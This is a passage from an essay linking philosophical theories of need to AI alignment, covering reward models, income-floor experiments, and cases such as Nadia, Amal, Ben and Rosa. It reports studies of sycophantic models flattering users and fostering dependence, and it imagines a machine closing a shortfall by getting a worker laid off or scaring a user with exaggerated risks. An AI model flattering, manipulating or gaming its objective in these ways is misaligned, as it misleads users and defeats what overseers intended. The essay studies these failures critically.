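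Need theorists usually reply that people in need can take part in the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Braybrooke, like Doyal and Gough, wants the procedure to include these people. *Basic needs in normative contexts* suggests local workshops and citizens' juries, and points out that a state can make education available without forcing an adult to read a book. The people concerned can also choose how their needs are met, since an appropriate education may differ greatly between the Yanomami of the Amazon and people in China.

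Letting people choose the means of meeting their needs is often a good reply, but it gives the scholars very little, because they wanted more than a choice between a rowing machine and a treadmill. *Basic needs in normative contexts* acknowledges that objective theories inherently tend towards paternalism, because they imply that a whole culture can be mistaken about whether it needs education, just as a diabetic can think she needs sugar when she needs insulin. If people may choose only the means, outsiders still decide which needs they have and how much these matter. To answer the scholars, a theorist must let them take part in that decision too.

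Letting the scholars take part in the decision raises another problem, because they may disagree. Suppose nine of them vote for the library, but the tenth has a weak heart and her doctor has told her to exercise. No outsider imposed the decision on her, and she had the same vote as everyone else, but she may still think her colleagues should have given her need more weight than their convenience.

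### Can groups agree on a minimum?

The scholar with the weak heart might have done better if nobody had known who had the condition. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing principles for a society without knowing what place they would have in it. Rawls thought they would choose principles that made the worst-off people as well off as possible, and Harsanyi thought they would choose principles that maximised average well-being.

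Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tried this with groups of five students in Canada, Poland and the United States. The students read about four principles for distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a certain minimum, or floor
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest

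The students had to pass a test on the principles before they could continue. In the basic version, they also made four practice choices, each of which paid a dollar for every $10,000 of the income they drew. Then they discussed the principles for as long as they liked, with the option of proposing their own, and voted by secret ballot. If all five agreed, each drew an income at random from a distribution that fitted their principle, for higher stakes than in the practice choices. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. In some later versions, the students earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes, but they chose a principle before they knew what the task would be.

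Seventy-six of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous reached agreement. The other seven were all in Poland, where the organisers had mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes. Including a few that decided by majority, 81 groups chose a principle. About 78 per cent of the 81 chose a guaranteed income floor. Ten groups chose to maximise the average income, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income, as Rawls's principle requires.

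The students agreed less in their private rankings. Every member ranked the group's choice first in only 20 of the 76 unanimous groups, so most of these groups included someone who accepted a principle that was not her first choice. At the start, 57 per cent of the students already ranked a floor first, and this rose to 70 per cent after the discussion and vote. A floor gained no support overall in the groups where the experimenters imposed it, which suggests that the discussion persuaded people.

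Reader's *A Philosophy of Need* reports that Gillian Brock has used these results to argue that liberal theories of justice underestimate how much priority people would give to need. The recorded discussions partly support her, since many students said they didn't want anyone to starve. But others wanted an income floor because it would reduce crime, or because they didn't want to leave the experiment with nothing. People can want a floor as insurance against a low income without having any view about what others need.

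The groups that agreed on a floor set it at different levels. Of the 61 groups that named a simple dollar figure, one chose $2,000 a year, three chose $24,000, and more than half chose something between $10,000 and $13,000. The average was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at each of the three North American universities, but $19,700 in Warsaw.

The students worked through a sample problem that shows how much the level matters. They had to choose among four societies, each with five income classes. The table shows the result of applying different principles, assuming the classes are equal in size.

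| Principle | Society selected | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximise the average | first | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| maximise the average with a floor of $10,000 | first | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| maximise the average with a floor of $14,000 | third | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| maximise the average with a floor of $15,000 | fourth | $15,000 | $18,200 |
| maximise the lowest income | fourth | $15,000 | $18,200 |

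A group that sets the floor at $10,000 gets the same society as a group that rejects floors, while a group that sets it at $15,000 gets the society that Rawls's principle selects. Two groups can therefore both vote for a floor and end up with societies as different as if one had followed Rawls and the other had rejected floors.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that the students' social backgrounds did not predict the different levels, but their general attitudes to redistribution accounted for 44 per cent of the variation, and attitudes and location together for 57 per cent. The researchers think each group bargained over the level, weighing the needs of the poor against what earners are entitled to and against the incentive to work. One student feared that nobody would bother to get a degree if the floor were $18,000. Not knowing their future incomes made it harder for the students to favour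 themselves, but they still disagreed about what people at the bottom should have.

More recent experiments use vignettes, or short invented cases. Bauer, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Need, Equity, and Accountability*, asked German adults to divide firewood between two people who differed in how much heat they needed or in how much wood they could chop. Participants gave the needier person more than she had contributed, but not enough to make up fully for her greater need. They gave less to people who were responsible for their own disadvantage. Bauer and Romann, in *Equal Deeds, Different Needs*, gave 400 people in Germany a similar choice. The two people in the vignette had contributed equally, but one needed more. The study varied why that person needed more and what the good was needed for.

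The Experimental Philosophy Blog reports that participants in this research attach most importance to needs for survival, followed by decency, belonging and autonomy. If this is right, Doyal and Gough cannot rely on public opinion to justify placing autonomy beside health as a basic need. But a ranking for a whole sample can hide a lot of disagreement, because some participants may put autonomy first while many more put it last.

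These studies can show whether people respond to a need once they know about it, but they show much less about how people would settle what somebody needs, because the researchers usually decide that for them. In a laboratory experiment, Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020, *The impact of need on distributive decisions*) also assigned each participant a need threshold. They wanted to observe what people do, since most of the evidence on need records only what people say. Their experiment can show how a known threshold affects sharing, but it leaves out the argument Joan would have with her council about where the threshold should be.

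## What would a machine have to be told before it could serve needs?

The experimenters who gave each participant a need threshold could choose it because they designed the experiment. Anyone who wants a machine to serve people's needs has to supply a threshold too. The usual way of training AI systems doesn't provide one, because it relies on people's preferences.

Engineers use *alignment* to mean the attempt to make an AI system act in accordance with chosen human instructions, preferences, interests or values. Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that developers of most widely used systems assume a system that follows people's preferences will also follow their values. The way these systems are trained shows what this assumption leaves out.

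### Learning from compared answers

At the core of a chatbot is a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge quantity of text to predict how a passage will continue. Developers then use people's judgements to make its answers more useful. Suppose that Nadia has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot whether she ought to apologise. In outline, the training goes like this:

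1. The model produces two answers. One tells Nadia that she did nothing wrong, and the other describes how the quarrel may have looked to her sister. Nadia, or a paid rater, picks the better answer.
2. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second program, the *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. They adjust it until the answers that people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
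3. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the second step is:

> probability that people pick A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 and the other answer scores 1, people should pick A about 73 per cent of the time. The same holds for scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. So the scores rank answers from worse to better, but no score marks the point at which an answer is good enough for Nadia.

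Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now also generate training material from written specifications of how a model should behave, though human feedback is still central.

Nadia's choice records which answer she picked, but not why she picked it, whether she would pick it again next week, or what she must do to stay on good terms with her sister. Developers could tell their raters to pick whichever answer the user needs. The raters would then apply a standard, but it would come from the developers' instructions or the raters' own ideas, and the data would still consist of choices between answers.

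### When approval is a poor guide

Three recent studies suggest that people often don't approve of the answers that are good for them, which is the main reason this matters.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied quarrels like Nadia's. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement or flattery. The researchers selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all by posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading AI models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

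The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the model again.

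There was no neutral condition, so the disapproval may have caused some of the difference. The experiment also measured only what people intended to do, so some may have apologised anyway. But the experiment shows how step 1 can go wrong. If Nadia is like these participants, she will prefer the answer that makes her less likely to ring her sister.

People's approval can also change with time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a language model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder towards users. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

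In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warm versions felt 6 points more distress at parting from the model and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health, which the researchers measured with questionnaires on problems such as depression, anxiety and loneliness, was no better or worse than that of people with cold versions. A developer who relied on ratings from the first session would therefore choose a warm model and overestimate how much people would keep enjoying it.

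Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use by having AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from a single week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace her value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her own values. The most common kind of severe potential, for distorting beliefs, appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three effects.

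In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that the chatbot had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". However, people who leave feedback may not be typical, and the researchers could seldom tell from a conversation what a user's values were. They also acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else's judgement.

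The three studies show that approval can reward the wrong answers, but not how much training on approval makes the problem worse, because none of the teams trained a model this way and then measured the effects on its users. Sharma and colleagues come closest to testing this. They found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

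Each team had to compare approval with something else to conclude that approval and interests differed. Cheng and colleagues used a forum's verdicts and people's willingness to make up, Kirk and colleagues used measures of health, and Sharma and colleagues used the person's own values. Somebody could dispute any of these standards. For example, if Nadia's sister has bullied her for years, Nadia may be better off not apologising. But without a standard, the researchers would have found only that people liked the answers.

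### Can a machine work out what people really prefer?

A defender of preferences could say that the measurement is at fault. Nadia would rather have a sister than a compliment, and a better system would learn this from the rest of her behaviour. The data from Kirk and colleagues partly support this reply, since people corrected their first impressions in later ratings.

But nobody can simply read preferences off behaviour either. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result about this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treated a person's behaviour as the product of two things, what she wants (R) and how she turns wants into actions (p, her "planner"):

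> behaviour = p(R)

An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour. The table gives three pairs that would all lead Nadia to pick the flattering answer every time.

| What Nadia wants, R | How she chooses, p |
|---|---|
| reassurance | she picks whatever gives her most of what she wants |
| to avoid reassurance | she picks whatever gives her least of what she wants |
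| neither | she picks flattering answers out of habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a complete record of Nadia's behaviour could not rule out that she dislikes reassurance and always chooses it by mistake, though hardly anyone would believe this. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help enough, because an absurd explanation can be about as simple as a sensible one. To rule out the absurd ones, an observer has to assume something about how people choose.

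The result shows that engineers have to supply these assumptions, not that Nadia's desires are unknowable, since we make such assumptions about one another all the time. The formula for the reward model already includes the assumption that people usually pick the answer they value more, and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. That assumption is wrong for someone who falls for flattery whenever she is upset.

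Later work has given engineers more reasons for caution. Li cites a 2019 study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference could not explain. Li also distinguishes *revealed* preferences, which people act on, from *ideal* preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. A workshop paper, *Position* (2026), rejects aggregated human preferences as a target and appeals instead to what people want from AI when they reflect, such as accuracy and honesty. This is closer to an ideal preference, but someone has to decide how much reflection and information is enough.

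The machine may also change the preferences it is supposed to follow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction with AI systems. If success means satisfying whatever preferences people express, a system that shapes what they want can succeed as well as one that respects their choices. The warm models in Kirk and colleagues' experiment increased people's desire for AI companionship. A developer who later asked those people what they wanted would partly be measuring the models' effect.

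### Two objectives

Designers who want a machine to serve needs could give it a different objective, based on how far people fall below a standard. Let x be a person's present level and S the threshold she ought to reach. Her shortfall is:

> shortfall = max(0, S − x)

"Max" means the larger of the two numbers, so the shortfall is S − x for someone below the threshold and 0 for everyone else.

| | Preference objective | Need objective |
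|---|---|---|
| What designers supply | a ranking of outcomes, or scores that reproduce it | a threshold S and a present level x for each person |
| What counts as success | an outcome as high in the ranking as possible | shortfalls as small as possible |
| When to stop | when no available outcome ranks higher | when everyone has reached S |
| A change that makes no difference | adding the same number to every score | giving more to someone who is already above S |

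The two objectives have something in common, because anyone who cares only about shortfalls can rank outcomes by them, and her choices may then reveal a threshold. If a relief worker always stops filling a plate at 1,900 kilocalories, an observer can guess what S is. The observer has then learned which threshold the worker applies to other people, but not whether it is the right one. Nadia's choice between two answers about her sister reveals even less, since she may not have been applying a threshold.

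Before a machine could pursue the need objective, somebody would have to specify five things that ordinary choices do not supply:

- *The standard.* This is Y in the four-place form. The machine's designers have to say whether x measures health, income, weight or something else.
- *The threshold.* They have to say how much of it is enough, and whether S is the same for everyone.
- *The relevant circumstances.* These are the facts, C, that the machine treats as fixed when it works out what a person must have.
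- *The admissible means.* The designers have to say which X's the machine may use to close the gap, and what it may not touch.
- *A rule for weighing shortfalls.* When the machine cannot help everyone, it has to have some way of comparing one person's shortfall with another's.

The four-place form does not include a rule for weighing different people's claims, because a claim of need may concern only one person. A preference objective also requires such a rule if it covers more than one person. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons may give the most influence to whoever supplies the most comparisons, whether or not anyone intended this.

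### Amal and Ben

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Amal works in a shop and eats 1,400 kilocalories a day, while Ben carries bricks on a building site and eats 2,000. A machine gives extra food to whoever has the larger shortfall.

| Standard | Amal requires | Amal's shortfall | Ben requires | Ben's shortfall | Whom the machine helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maintaining weight at rest | 1,500 | 100 | 1,800 | 0 | Amal |
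| doing their usual work | 1,900 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 | Ben |

The machine switches from Amal to Ben only because the designers have changed the standard. What each person eats and the rule the machine follows have stayed the same. Better measurements of what the two of them eat would not show which standard to use. Using the figures for rest could be reasonable if Ben may stop working whenever he likes, but it would be hard to justify if his children depend on his wages.

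If the designers choose the standard of doing one's usual work, and the machine has only 500 kilocalories to give away, the outcome depends on the weighing rule.

| Rule | Who gets the 500 | Amal's remaining shortfall | Ben's remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| help the larger shortfall | Ben | 500 | 500 |
| leave as few people as possible below the threshold | Amal | 0 | 1,000 |
| make the total shortfall as small as possible | either | 500, or 0 if she gets the food | 500, or 1,000 if he doesn't |

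The formula for the shortfall gives no reason to prefer any of these rules, just as we could not derive a rule for weighing Ruth's lungs against Peter's hip from the medical facts.

The machine would also have to be told about people's circumstances. If Ben's employer buys a hoist and he now requires only 2,400 kilocalories, his shortfall drops to 400 and Amal's becomes larger than his. Unless the machine's records included the hoist, it would keep sending the food to Ben.

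The hoist also shows why designers have to restrict the means. A machine can reduce S − x by raising x, but also by lowering S. If it could influence the site's rota, it could eliminate Ben's shortfall by getting him laid off, since at rest he would require only 1,800. The designers presumably want it to feed him. They could forbid it to interfere with his job, or fix S at the start, but with a fixed S it would not account for the hoist. So a need objective has the same problem that *Constructive Alignment* raises about preferences, which is that the machine may be able to change the target instead of reaching it.

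Data on what people buy would not fill these gaps. *Open-Set Living Need Prediction with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicts customers' "living needs" so that a platform can find services for them. The system organises its predictions by Maslow's hierarchy, counting food delivery as serving physiological needs and education as serving growth needs. An earlier list of 21 types of need came from user reviews, with expert guidance. The paper defends using Maslow partly by arguing that his levels correlate with what consumers buy.

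A delivery company may find such predictions useful, but they are about what a customer is likely to order. If Amal can't afford deliveries, she leaves few orders or reviews to learn from, although she falls short on both standards in the example. A well-fed customer who orders a second pudding has no shortfall but supplies plenty of data about a "physiological need".

### Needs-aware AI

Ryan Watkins and Soheil Human have argued that AI developers should take needs seriously, but they do not think anyone is ready to specify the details. In *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they note that people often say AI should "serve human needs", although the many disciplines that study needs have not agreed on what a need is. They worry that developers who do not take needs seriously will build systems that merely satisfy passing wants, because people will pay for those.

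Human and Watkins's longer article, *Needs and artificial intelligence* (2022), lists seven definitions of need from different fields. Applying a few of them to Ben shows how much the choice matters. Suppose he is trying to lose weight and is happy with his 2,000 kilocalories.

- If needs are things without which a person will be seriously harmed, Ben needs more food only if his diet will damage his health or cause an accident on the scaffolding.
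- If a need is a measured discrepancy between the current state and the desired one, and the desire in question is Ben's, he doesn't need more food.
- If needs are objective deficiencies that a person may fail to recognise, he may need more food, depending on what counts as a deficiency.

A machine that used the discrepancy definition of need would still be serving desires, because the definition takes the standard S in the formula max(0, S − x) from what somebody desires. Engineers may like this definition because it looks the most like the formula. Human and Watkins do better in their nutrition example, where they measure the gap from what a person must have to keep functioning well. Even then, a designer has to decide whether Ben is functioning well if he can keep his weight steady in bed, or only if he can carry bricks.

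Human and Watkins suggest that a health service and a criminal court might use different working definitions of need, rather than one universal definition. This is sensible if each states its standard. They also criticise designers of conversational AI for assuming that people can easily tell their needs from their wants, and that a machine can easily identify what would satisfy them. For example, Nadia may type that she needs to know she did the right thing when she mostly wants to be told that she did.

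They overstate the difficulty when they cite McLeod as questioning whether people can know their needs at all, since he allows that people can infer them. A machine that asked Amal about her meals and her job could therefore learn a good deal about what she must eat, provided somebody had told it what the food was for.

Later researchers have been more specific about the ends they have in mind. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) proposes examining whether relationships with AI support or undermine people's autonomy, competence and relatedness (their connection with others). *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks how AI systems can align with "our needs" and calls for systems that actively support human flourishing as well as prevent harm. Each offers an answer to "What for?", but both still leave decisions to the designer, and flourishing leaves more than relatedness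 does. Even a designer who accepts relatedness as a standard has to decide how many evenings alone with a chatbot are too many.

Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (*Toward Needs-Conscious Design*, 2025) worked with participants on a framework for AI that helps people communicate with one another. The participants identified a problem the researchers call "Empathy Fog", uncertainty about how much attention and effort the other person has put in. If a chatbot composes Nadia's apology, her sister may receive a better letter than Nadia could have written and still not know whether Nadia is sorry. A system that treated the letter as the need would count this as a success, but if the sisters need to be reconciled, the letter is only a means to that and may be a poor one.

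The more fully designers specify the needs a machine should serve, the more they decide on other people's behalf. Watkins and Human give the example of medical software, which has much more power if it determines what a patient needs than if it only offers her options. Human and Watkins add that such a system might manipulate people by persuading them that they need one thing and not another. Sharma and colleagues would object even to a well-meaning system. They think people have to discover their own values, and that an assistant that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them.

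That is a strong objection to software that tells Nadia what her relationship with her sister should be like. It is weaker against software that warns Amal she is eating too little to keep her weight steady, a claim she can check on her bathroom scales. Both users should be able to see which standard the software applies. If a patient reads only that she needs an operation, she can't tell whether she would die without it or just have trouble climbing stairs.

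## Who could agree on the standard that a machine applies?

A patient who can see which standard a machine applies may still think it is the wrong one. Suppose Rosa, who has high blood pressure, asks a dietary assistant to plan her dinners and use up the salt cod in her fridge. Britain's National Health Service advises adults to eat no more than 6 grams of salt a day, while the World Health Organization recommends less than 5. If Rosa's meals add up to 5.5 grams a day, she needs to cut down according to the WHO but not according to the NHS. She may also care more about using up the cod than about meeting either standard.

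### Six targets

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six things that an AI system could follow. They lead to different dinners for Rosa.

| Target | What the assistant does | The standard it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| instructions | puts all the cod in tonight's stew, because she said to use it up | only what she typed |
| intentions | spreads the cod over several dinners, as she meant | her own purpose |
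| revealed preferences | plans salty dinners, because she usually chooses them | none for what is good for her, though it assumes something about how she chooses |
| informed preferences | plans what she would want if she reasoned well and knew what salt does to her | a standard of good reasoning and sufficient information |
| interests | plans what is best for her, whatever she wants | a view of what makes her life go well |
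| values | does what it morally ought to do, perhaps leaving out the cod to protect fish stocks | moral beliefs that she or her society holds |

Instructions taken literally go wrong as King Midas's wish did, when everything he touched turned to gold. Intentions are a better guide, but people can intend harm or be badly informed. Gabriel raises more objections to revealed preferences, because people choose things that hurt them, want to restrict how others live, and may have learned to want little because they never had much. Better information would correct only Rosa's mistakes, since a well-informed person can still pursue a harmful goal.

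A machine that follows interests or values may apply a standard that Rosa doesn't share. But a machine that follows instructions can serve needs too, if she supplies the standard herself. For example, the instruction "Keep my blood pressure below 140" includes a threshold.

Gabriel thinks disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, since most people count things like health, nutrition and social relationships as parts of it. But knowing everyone's interests would not settle how a machine should resolve conflicts between people, or whether animals count, and stealing can be in someone's interest. He therefore prefers moral principles, which can combine several of the targets. One such principle is that the assistant should do what Rosa asks unless this would harm somebody else.

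He also warns engineers against building the machine first and choosing its principles later. Many systems learn by maximising a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that tell us to maximise some good, but fits less well with theories about rights or about having enough. A system can still handle a threshold by minimising the shortfall, but a rule such as "never deceive Rosa for the sake of her arteries" is harder to turn into a score.

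### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel thinks that even if somebody discovered the true moral theory, other reasonable people would still reject it, because evidence and argument don't bring everyone to the same beliefs about how to live. Building that theory into powerful machines would impose it on them. He concludes that we should look for principles that people can accept as fair while keeping their different moralities, and he considers three ways of finding them.

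One of Gabriel's proposals is to look for an overlapping consensus of the kind Nussbaum claimed for her capabilities, and he thinks human rights may have one. But rights against interference, which have the widest support, give a dietary assistant little guidance on what to recommend. A right to adequate food gives more guidance but has less support. Published codes of AI ethics have a similar problem. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but also differences in how people interpreted them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa and South America were among the regions with little representation.

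Another way is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society, as in Rawls's thought experiment. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and perhaps to benefit the worst-off most. This seems plausible, but the students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments agreed on having an income floor far more readily than on its level. Similarly, not knowing their own blood pressure probably wouldn't lead people to agree on whether the standard for salt should be 5 grams or 6.

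The remaining way is to combine people's views by voting. Social choice theorists have proved that every rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates some condition that looks very mild. Gabriel is more hopeful about votes on principles, after public discussion, than about machines that continuously add up everybody's preferences. A vote can give a principle legitimacy, but the people who lose may think, like the scholar with the weak heart, that their needs deserved more weight.

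### Standards that belong to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes Gabriel's approach more specific. It argues that each AI system should follow normative standards that suit its social role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should do what a good assistant does. Everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate these standards, the paper argues.

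Their case against treating preferences as the target begins with the idea that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone cares about. Rosa may ask for cod because she loves the taste, because her mother cooked it every Friday, or just because it is in the fridge. Given her reason, a machine could suggest fresh cod in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

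People also face choices between things they can't compare. Rosa may be unable to say whether her Friday dish is worth a slightly higher risk of a stroke, but a single numerical score has to place one option above the other or make them equal. People's preferences change too. If Rosa would have given up cod at sixty but refuses to at seventy, though she has learned nothing more about salt, the machine can't work out from her preferences which of them to follow.

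Adding more people makes matters worse. Defenders of aggregation often appeal to a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person, and the machine, satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice, so that a number U can represent how good each finds an outcome x. If the machine also prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its own ranking must have this form:

> U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

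The weights, w, are fixed, but the theorem doesn't determine what they should be. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. To apply the formula, someone has to decide how much one person's enjoyment of cod counts against another's dislike of the smell. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that any such comparison requires a moral justification that the theorem can't supply.

They also point out that developers already use role-based standards without describing them that way. Raters who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and may not want either answer for themselves. The machine therefore learns an approximation of those standards. This fairly describes much current training, though it leaves the raters to decide what "helpful" means in cases such as Rosa's request for salt cod.

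### Advising Rosa

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's values, helps her make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and doesn't manipulate her. It also respects other people. So a good dietary assistant should ask Rosa why she wants the cod and tell her what the salt is likely to do. If she is cooking for a brother with kidney disease, it should mention his condition as well.

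These standards give a good deal of guidance on how to advise Rosa, but much less on what to advise. In the four-place form, they limit the means the assistant may use but do not supply Y. If the assistant tells her she needs less salt, someone must still have chosen between 5 grams and 6, or decided that her pleasure matters more than either.

Patients and dietitians are obvious candidates to take part in that choice. Food manufacturers would also be affected, because a low limit would cost them sales. If a fair agreement had to leave every party better off, they could hold out for a higher limit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding idea of fairness, which requires a standard to be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. On this view, lost crisp sales are a poor reason to reject a limit that prevents strokes. Rosa could much more reasonably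 object that she is seventy and enjoys her food, at least if she couldn't opt out of the limit.

Suppose she hears about the risk and says she would rather have the cod. On this account, the assistant should respect her decision and plan the dinners. It should not withdraw what it said about salt, because she still needs to eat less of it to keep her blood pressure down. But she has rejected the standard, so the assistant should stop telling her, without qualification, that she needs to cut down. Brandon gave John the same advice about Mary's dress.

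Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider what happens when people can't agree on a standard. One answer is to use the norms that people would agree on if they bargained. Another is that disagreement does little damage where a system hardly affects outsiders, since people can use different systems, so Rosa can choose an assistant that gives more weight to flavour. Disagreement becomes dangerous only where a system seriously harms others, and in those cases the researchers hope that people will at least settle on minimum safety standards.

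This works well for Rosa, who is an adult making a decision mainly about herself. It works less well for a woman with anorexia who asks for a diet that will starve her. She may reject the standard because of the very illness that makes it matter. The assistant can't respect her values until somebody has decided which of her wishes express them. Her freedom to choose another assistant also makes her less safe.

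### What people ask for

If people are to agree on standards for machines, it helps to know what they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. An earlier survey, PRISM, had asked them to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave and to describe in two to five sentences the traits and behaviour they wanted.

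One researcher read every answer and recorded the values requested or rejected in each, using a list adapted from earlier research. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers, and a language model coded all of them for comparison. The two researchers agreed moderately well, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent. No other value exceeded 23 per cent, the figure for friendliness and care. People also meant different things by truth. Some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, while others wanted all sides of a question or facts that were unpopular. A few values divided people openly:

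| Trait | Share who mentioned it | Of these, wanted it | Had mixed views | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human-like behaviour | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| guardrails on what the AI may say or do | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

Many answers also had conditions, such as never sounding human unless the user asks for it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model, trained on choices between two answers, is unlikely to capture all this.

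Their evidence for different meanings and conditions is strong, but the low percentages are easy to misread. Someone who doesn't mention politeness may still want it, and the researchers warn that people answered with whatever came to mind first. Only four of the 1,500 people asked for anything coded as health, but it would be absurd to infer that the others want a dietary assistant to ignore health. The figures are therefore clearer evidence of different priorities than of conflict. The sample also includes few people from Africa, South America and Asia.

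The researchers compared some of these wishes with behaviour by checking 50 of the participants' conversations with language models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how people who want the truth can train a machine to get things wrong.

### A floor drawn from aspirations

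*Position*, the 2026 workshop paper that rejects aggregated preferences, treats this gap as the central problem. It proposes a minimum standard that no culture's preferences may override. Under this standard, a machine should pursue competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Above that minimum, machines may adapt to different users in their manners and in how they handle genuine trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation.

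The paper replies to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that negotiation may make bad values look legitimate. If the people negotiating think bribery is normal, they may agree on a machine that helps with bribes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that such an agreement is unfair to people who can't afford to pay. But they can give that answer only by relying on their more demanding idea of fairness, which already partly serves as a floor.

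*Position* also addresses the objection that the floor is just a set of Western values. It argues that we can check accuracy against reality, and honesty against what the system itself represents as true, without asking what any population prefers. This does distinguish them from standards that come only from opinion. The argument is less convincing for competence, because whether a plan works depends on what it is for. The paper accepts this and lets the user's goal decide, so Rosa's assistant is judged on lowering her blood pressure or on pleasing her, depending on which she asked for.

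So the floor applies mainly to the factual part of a claim of need. It forbids the assistant to tell Rosa that salt is harmless, but doesn't settle how much risk she should accept. Even adaptations that *Position* calls superficial, such as dietary defaults, can bear on what people need. If an assistant wrongly assumes that a user is vegan, it will wrongly tell her that she needs another source of vitamin B12.

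One of the paper's examples suggests that the floor is too low. The paper cites UNICEF estimates that about 80 per cent of the world's children aged 2 to 14 undergo violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary for a proper upbringing. It presents this as a reason not to copy local values. But hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a machine could explain the harms accurately and still help a parent who cares most about obedience. To refuse, it would have to apply a standard for how children should fare. *Position* does say that limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain, but setting those limits still requires deciding which harms count.

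*Position* is strongest on deception. A machine rewarded for good outcomes may learn that frightening people improves their diets. It could then exaggerate the danger of one piece of cod, and Rosa might live longer as a result. *Position* therefore requires the machine to be honest in pursuing her health, however much she would benefit from a lie. This requirement protects her even if the machine has chosen the right standard.

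### What developers have written

Developers have already had to choose a standard. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a formal framework and favours AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the Spec, says that users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines. It also says that models should try to understand users' goals, give critical feedback and help users "make their own best decisions" without steering them towards an agenda, which would suit Rosa well.

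OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), which record changes up to 18 August 2026, explain that rules at the "root" level take priority over instructions from developers and users, and that nobody can override them in a conversation. In October 2025 the company added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. Later updates added principles for teenagers, including some on relationships with the assistant.

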